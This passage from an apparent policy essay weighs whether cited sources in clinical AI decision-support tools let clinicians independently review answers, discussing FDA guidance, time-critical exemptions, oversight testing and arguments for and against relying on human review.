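Regulators also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. For a system that cites guidelines, a checklist could confirm that every answer has a working link. An experiment could give clinicians wrong answers with working links and count how many they reject. A product might easily pass the checklist even if clinicians accepted many of the wrong answers in the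 experiment.

### What current products let a clinician review

Products differ in how much they help a reader check their claims. In the 2025 audit, Gemini's citations linked to the relevant part of a page, which lets a clinician check a claim much faster than a list of references at the end of the answer does.

The assistant in the Shenzhen hospital fell short in another way by not naming or dating the document behind a finding. FDA's recommendation to identify sources and their dates addresses this sort of problem, although FDA has no authority over a hospital in Shenzhen.

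A company that says every answer has references is describing what its product displays. Independent reviewers can test whether the references exist and support the answer, as SourceCheckup did for general chatbots. Neither the company's assurance nor such an audit shows how clinicians respond when an answer is wrong, so a hospital that relies on them to choose a product does not know how many errors its staff would catch.

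### Whether the clinician has time

FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as sepsis alarms, from the exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Some lawyers think FDA had no authority to add this condition. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports regulatory attorney Brad Thompson's objection that time-critical decisions are not part of the statute.

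FDA has not set a numerical limit for what counts as "time-critical". At the 2022 webinar, a participant from Duke asked how to define the term, given that a doctor needs time to read the relevant literature. The FDA official replied that there was no single cut-off because it depends on the condition and the setting.

The urgency of a decision also differs from the time available for checking. A bladder infection in pregnancy is not time-critical in the way sepsis is, and it usually allows a doctor a few minutes to look something up, but she may have only two minutes before the next patient. In its examples of software that meets the fourth criterion, FDA describes the intended user as someone "expected to have sufficient time and training", but it does not recommend measuring whether users have either.

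Suppose a recommendation rests on three trial reports of 5,000 words each. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about an hour. A doctor could read only the three decisive paragraphs in about two minutes, but she would then depend on the software to find them. Much of the appeal of these systems is that they save hours of searching, and a thorough review would use up some of that time.

### The case for relying on review

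The clinician can get information that the software may lack by examining the patient, asking about allergies and noticing that the question left out an important detail. Her professional training and her duty to the patient are also good reasons for the final decision to remain hers. Displayed sources give her a way to challenge the answer that she would not have with a recommendation alone.

Sources also remain useful after the doctor's decision. A pharmacist can open the cited guideline before dispensing the drug, and a hospital can review a series of answers or investigate one that caused harm. These reviewers may have much more time than the doctor who asked the question.

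A group of users can also catch an error that most of its members miss. If 20 clinicians receive the same wrong answer and each independently has a 10% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is 88% (1 − 0.9 to the power of 20). If someone who catches it reports it, the developer can correct the answer for everyone. On average, though, 18 of the 20 would already have accepted it. The benefit also depends on a working reporting system, and clinicians who share a misconception may all miss the error.

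### The case against

The checking that review requires is uncommon in the available studies. Lay readers opened sources in a minority of cases, and physicians who had to rate every source still abandoned some of their correct answers when the system was wrong. The physicians also had far less time than a full review would need, as may be true in a clinic.

Making a clinician responsible for an answer doesn't give her the means to check it. If the software's search misses a warning she doesn't already know about, she may be blamed for the resulting error. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* objects that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone looks over its output.

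The case for review is therefore stronger for audits and for decisions that allow time to read than for quick answers between patients. It is weakest when the clinician consults the system because she doesn't know the answer. She then depends mainly on the system's accuracy, and providing sources doesn't adequately replace testing that accuracy.

Developers could test the assumption by adding wrong answers with plausible sources to the usability testing that FDA already mentions. If clinicians with a realistic workload accepted most of those answers, working links and a clear description of the algorithm would be weak evidence that the product enables independent review in practice.
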